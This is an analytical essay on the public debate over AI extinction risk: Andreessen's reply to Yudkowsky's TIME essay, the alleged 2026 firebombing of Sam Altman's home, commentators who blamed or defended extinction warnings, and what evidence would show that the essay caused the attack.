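On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. The statement did not mention a ban, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed the three leading laboratories, were not opponents of AI.

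A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a reply to AI's critics of about 7,000 words. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He called people who think AI might kill everyone "true believers" and noted that some had helped invent the technology, with a link to a report about Hinton leaving Google. He wrote that "these actors" wanted extreme restrictions, ranging from a ban on developing AI to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war," and linked to the TIME essay there.

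Andreessen's list is partly defensible as a list of things that somebody had proposed. Yudkowsky did want the airstrikes, though not a nuclear war. But a few sentences later Andreessen wrote about the critics' "position" as if they had only one, and said it was "already calling for physical violence." He gave this as a reason to question their motives. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not called for airstrikes.

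Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen was treating Yudkowsky's extreme views as typical of AI critics. Jacobs called Yudkowsky "pretty weird" and "scarcely a typical critic of AI". Jacobs does not think there is any plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he had no stake in defending the people Andreessen was attacking.

Andreessen then used the airstrikes as evidence that concern about AI risk had become a cult. He reminded readers that some Californian cults, such as the Manson Family, ended in killing. Next, he took Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden upheaval will transform the world, and added his own examples in brackets. For the dramatic events that believers think can change the world, he inserted "airstrikes on datacenters" and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

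The essay does not propose nuclear strikes, but the idea has some basis in an older interview, in which Yudkowsky imagined a treaty that would have the United States and China both use nuclear weapons. Readers brought up the interview in 2026 while discussing *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Yudkowsky had since retracted the remark and apologized for it. He said he had been speaking off the cuff, before he made his serious proposal, and had been trying to picture a world that had survived rather than recommend a policy. Critics who quote the interview have better evidence than critics who cite TIME, but they ought to quote the retraction as well.

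Andreessen also described people who worry about hate speech and misinformation as another "kind of doomer", and said their concerns had branched off from the fear of extinction. But many of these people thought talk of extinction was a distraction, as Lazar and colleagues had argued the week before. Andreessen said they had introduced "AI alignment" as a new name, although researchers worried about extinction, including Yudkowsky, had been using it for years.

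Marc Andreessen divided the supporters of regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups that favored banning alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was evil, while the bootleggers made money selling it illegally. He cast researchers who fear AI as Baptists, and chief executives who want regulation as Bootleggers hoping to keep out competitors. He said anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for warning about AI is probably a Bootlegger too. This gave readers a reason to discount almost every signer of the extinction statement without considering whether the statement was true. His own firm invests in AI companies, but he did not apply the test to himself.

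Jacobs complained that Andreessen had only called people names, which isn't quite fair, because Andreessen also made two arguments. One was that AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody because it isn't alive, any more than a toaster is. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still picks moves that help it win. His other argument was that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way of telling when AI is becoming dangerous. Barnett and colleagues made that objection more carefully in 2025. It is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's mention of an airstrike.

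### The attacks of April 2026

At about four in the morning on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and authorities allege he was responsible for both incidents.

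*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a document that police found on the suspect. It discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. It also said that if the suspect was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. Prosecutors say he was also carrying the names and addresses of AI executives.

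Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs, and damaging property with explosives. The San Francisco district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

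Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people who had allegedly fired a gun from a car outside the same house. *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded* reports that both were released without charge that Thursday while the investigation continued. Officials attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

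Some of the violence that month had no apparent connection with fears of extinction. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) describes an attack on Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a new data center. Someone fired 13 bullets through his front door and left a sign that read "No Data Centers".

More is known about where Moreno-Gama spent his time online than about what he read. About two years before the attack, he joined a public chat server run by PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and said none explicitly called for violence, though one was ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

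He also joined a forum run by Stop AI, which favors civil disobedience. According to the group, as reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when told that it would. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner disappeared after an alleged assault on another of the group's leaders.

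*It's going to get ugly on the AI front* quotes at length a column that describes Moreno-Gama as a reader of Yudkowsky. The column mentions the 2025 book, but not which of Yudkowsky's writings he had read or when. The Associated Press's account of the court papers mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the TIME essay.

### The columns that blamed predictions of extinction

Within days, Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* that predictions of extinction had produced "a new wave of political violence." He cited the TIME essay by its full title, alongside Yudkowsky's book, the extinction statement and the work of the Future of Life Institute. He did not mention the airstrikes or Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force, so his readers could not tell that Yudkowsky had asked governments to act.

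Schachtel admitted that investigators had not confirmed a motive, and the condemnations from PauseAI and Stop AI seemed sincere to him. But he cited both the firebomb and the gunfire as evidence that the movement's "followers" were acting on its ideas. Nobody had shown that the people arrested over the gunfire had any views about AI.

His main argument was philosophical. He asked what moral framework allows people to do no more than write articles and give speeches if AI threatens everyone. Many people who worry about AI are drawn to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He reasoned that a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so an infinite or nearly infinite harm leaves "no logical ceiling on justified action."

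But as with Solana's comparison to abortion clinics, it matters whether the attack would work. Suppose firebombing an executive's house makes people who want a treaty look like terrorists, and so raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, that is eight million expected deaths. A consistent utilitarian who believed this would oppose the attack, and would oppose it more strongly if the threat from AI were worse.

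This reply is incomplete, because someone may wrongly convince himself that an attack would help. Schachtel wrote that no prominent figure had answered his question, but Yudkowsky had addressed this problem in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that people are very good at persuading themselves that the greater good requires them to break the rules, and that someone who knows this should keep to rules such as the one against murder even when a calculation seems to favor breaking them. This is the kind of moral framework Schachtel was asking for, though frightened readers may not follow it.

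Solana had reasoned the opposite way in 2023. He took the lack of attacks as a sign that people who predicted extinction didn't believe it, though he also warned Yudkowsky that he would get someone killed. People who fear AI have no way to behave well under the combined reasoning of the two columns, because being peaceful shows that they are insincere and violence by one of them shows what they all really believe.

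Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful case to Goldman. She said that nobody should be surprised if a person turns to "extreme action" after hearing Yudkowsky and others repeatedly predict that humanity will soon die out. She argued that such predictions might radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody called for violence. Her argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on Schachtel's claim that violence follows logically from the belief. It is a reason for writers to be careful about how they describe the danger, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

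Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, also made this accusation. He wrote on X that the attack was "the logical outcome" of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and told the people he called doomers that condemning the attack was not enough.

### The columns that disagreed

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it was easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the first kind could make violence more likely, and gave the Luddites as an example. These English textile workers began smashing machines in the 1810s after nobody listened to their complaints about what the machines were doing to their lives.

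The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* also discussed the Luddites, retelling the murder of a mill owner and the hanging of one of his killers. It condemned the attack on Altman and predicted more attacks.

Others blamed the industry. The column quoted in *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* argued that AI executives had spent a decade saying their technology might end humanity. It said they should "own this outcome" instead of blaming Yudkowsky, safety researchers or worried activists. It said the real sources of public anger were lost jobs, rising electricity bills and the power of a few rich men.

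Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled that Altman had once described superhuman AI as perhaps "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," and asked whether he shouldn't expect strong but peaceful reactions. It noted that Altman was urging people to work through the democratic process, while OpenAI had lobbied against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

If warning of extinction makes a person responsible for the firebomb, as Schachtel argues, then Altman helped cause the attack on his own house, because he signed the statement that Schachtel cites. Most people will find that absurd. The column that blamed the industry made the same mistake as Schachtel when it said that anyone who took the executives' warnings at face value would be rational to use force, without asking whether force would work.

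### How Yudkowsky and others responded

Yudkowsky's main answer was *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which defended the lawful use of force and argued that terrorism would fail. He wrote that if someone attacked one company, its researchers would move to another. He also warned against assuming that an act must be effective because it is terrible, writing that you can kill a hundred puppies "and still not save your kid." Movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, he argued, and those that abandon their morals lose public support and then fail.

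Soares, MIRI's president, made a related point in an X post included in The AI Daily Brief's roundup of reactions. He said that killing for a cause makes political leaders feel that supporting that cause would be giving in to terrorists. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible", and PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment.

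Some critics disliked the emphasis on whether violence works, pointing out that saying a murder would be ineffective is different from not wanting anyone to be murdered. Even some of Yudkowsky's sympathetic readers wished he had said more loudly that violence was wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, replied that people talk about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that such attacks are immoral. He also wrote that the leading people who fear extinction from AI had consistently condemned violence for years.

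Mowshowitz is right that somebody planning an attack may need to hear that it won't work, but the public is listening for whether the speaker thinks it would be wrong. A person who hears only the practical argument could reasonably wonder whether the speaker would still object if an attack would work. Speakers lose nothing by putting the moral objection first.

*You can't trust violence*, by another sympathizer, repeated the fear readers had expressed in March 2023. It warned that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a matter of national security, which would make international cooperation harder.

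### What would show that the essay caused the attack?

A claim that the essay led to the firebombing needs evidence for at least three things:

- Moreno-Gama read the essay, or learned its argument from someone who had.
- It changed what he believed or what he was willing to do.
- He would probably not have attacked anyone without it.

There is little evidence on the first point. He was 16 or 17 when the essay appeared and joined PauseAI's server about a year later. By then he could have come across the idea that AI could cause extinction in the laboratory heads' statement, in hundreds of news stories, or in a film. If he did read Yudkowsky, he may have read the book rather than the essay.

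If he wrote the document, it is evidence that a fear of extinction was part of his motive, but it doesn't show where the fear came from. The essay is unlikely to have led him from fear to private violence, since it asks for a treaty, and both activist groups whose forums he used prohibited violence.

The third is the hardest to establish. If he was psychotic and had never heard of AI risk, he might have attacked someone else for a different reason, or he might have harmed nobody. Psychosis and ideology can also work together, because psychotic people often build their delusions from ideas they have come across. A trial might produce evidence about this, such as his reading history, his drafts or testimony from people who knew him.

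Testing Weiss-Blatt's broader claim, that predictions of extinction make violence more likely, would require comparing people who have heard them with similar people who haven't. One attack isn't enough, because if ten million people read such a prediction and one of them throws a firebomb, the others are also part of the evidence. But even a tiny effect would matter to the victims, and a writer with millions of readers should assume that a few of them are unwell. Yudkowsky could have added a sentence to the essay saying that nobody should take the law into their own hands. He wrote on Twitter the next day that he did not endorse unlawful violence, but far fewer people will have seen that.

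The reader who predicted terrorism in March 2023 was partly right, because someone later attacked a person who works on AI, apparently out of fear of extinction. It is unknown whether the essay contributed to the attack.

### Did the discrediting work?

Two months after the essay, the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement endorsing the fear of extinction, which would have been foolish if the essay had made that fear disreputable. They may have felt safer signing because the statement was much milder than Yudkowsky's demand, as a radical flank effect would suggest. They may also have been planning to sign something like it anyway.

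The public did not become less worried either. In early April 2023, days after the essay came out, a YouGov poll found that 46 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026, five months after the attacks, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reported the Quinnipiac figure in its November 2026 comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

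The difference of 27 points probably overstates the change. It is easier to agree that something could threaten human survival than that it could end the human race, and the two organizations recruit and question people in different ways. Between the two polls, AI became far more capable and more than a billion people began using it. The essay might have raised concern, and its mention of airstrikes might have kept concern from rising further. YouGov's poll came after the essay, so it can't serve as a baseline, and no poll can separate the essay's influence from that of other events.

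Researchers could test this better with an experiment that shows one group of people the essay as published, a second group the same essay without the passages on enforcement, and a third group something unrelated, and asks all three how worried they are about AI and whom they trust on the subject. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarized a related 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about nonviolent protest made readers more favorable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Stories about violent protest had no clear effect. If that applies to AI, the firebomb may not have turned many people against the cause, but it may have failed to win support that a nonviolent protest might have won.

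Polls about extinction also don't measure the harm that the sympathizers feared most, since people can become more afraid of AI while trusting Yudkowsky and groups like PauseAI less. Andreessen wrote for readers in Washington, and three years later a White House adviser blamed the book's argument for a firebombing. A few officials refusing to meet with treaty advocates could affect a treaty's chances more than a shift of several points in a national poll.
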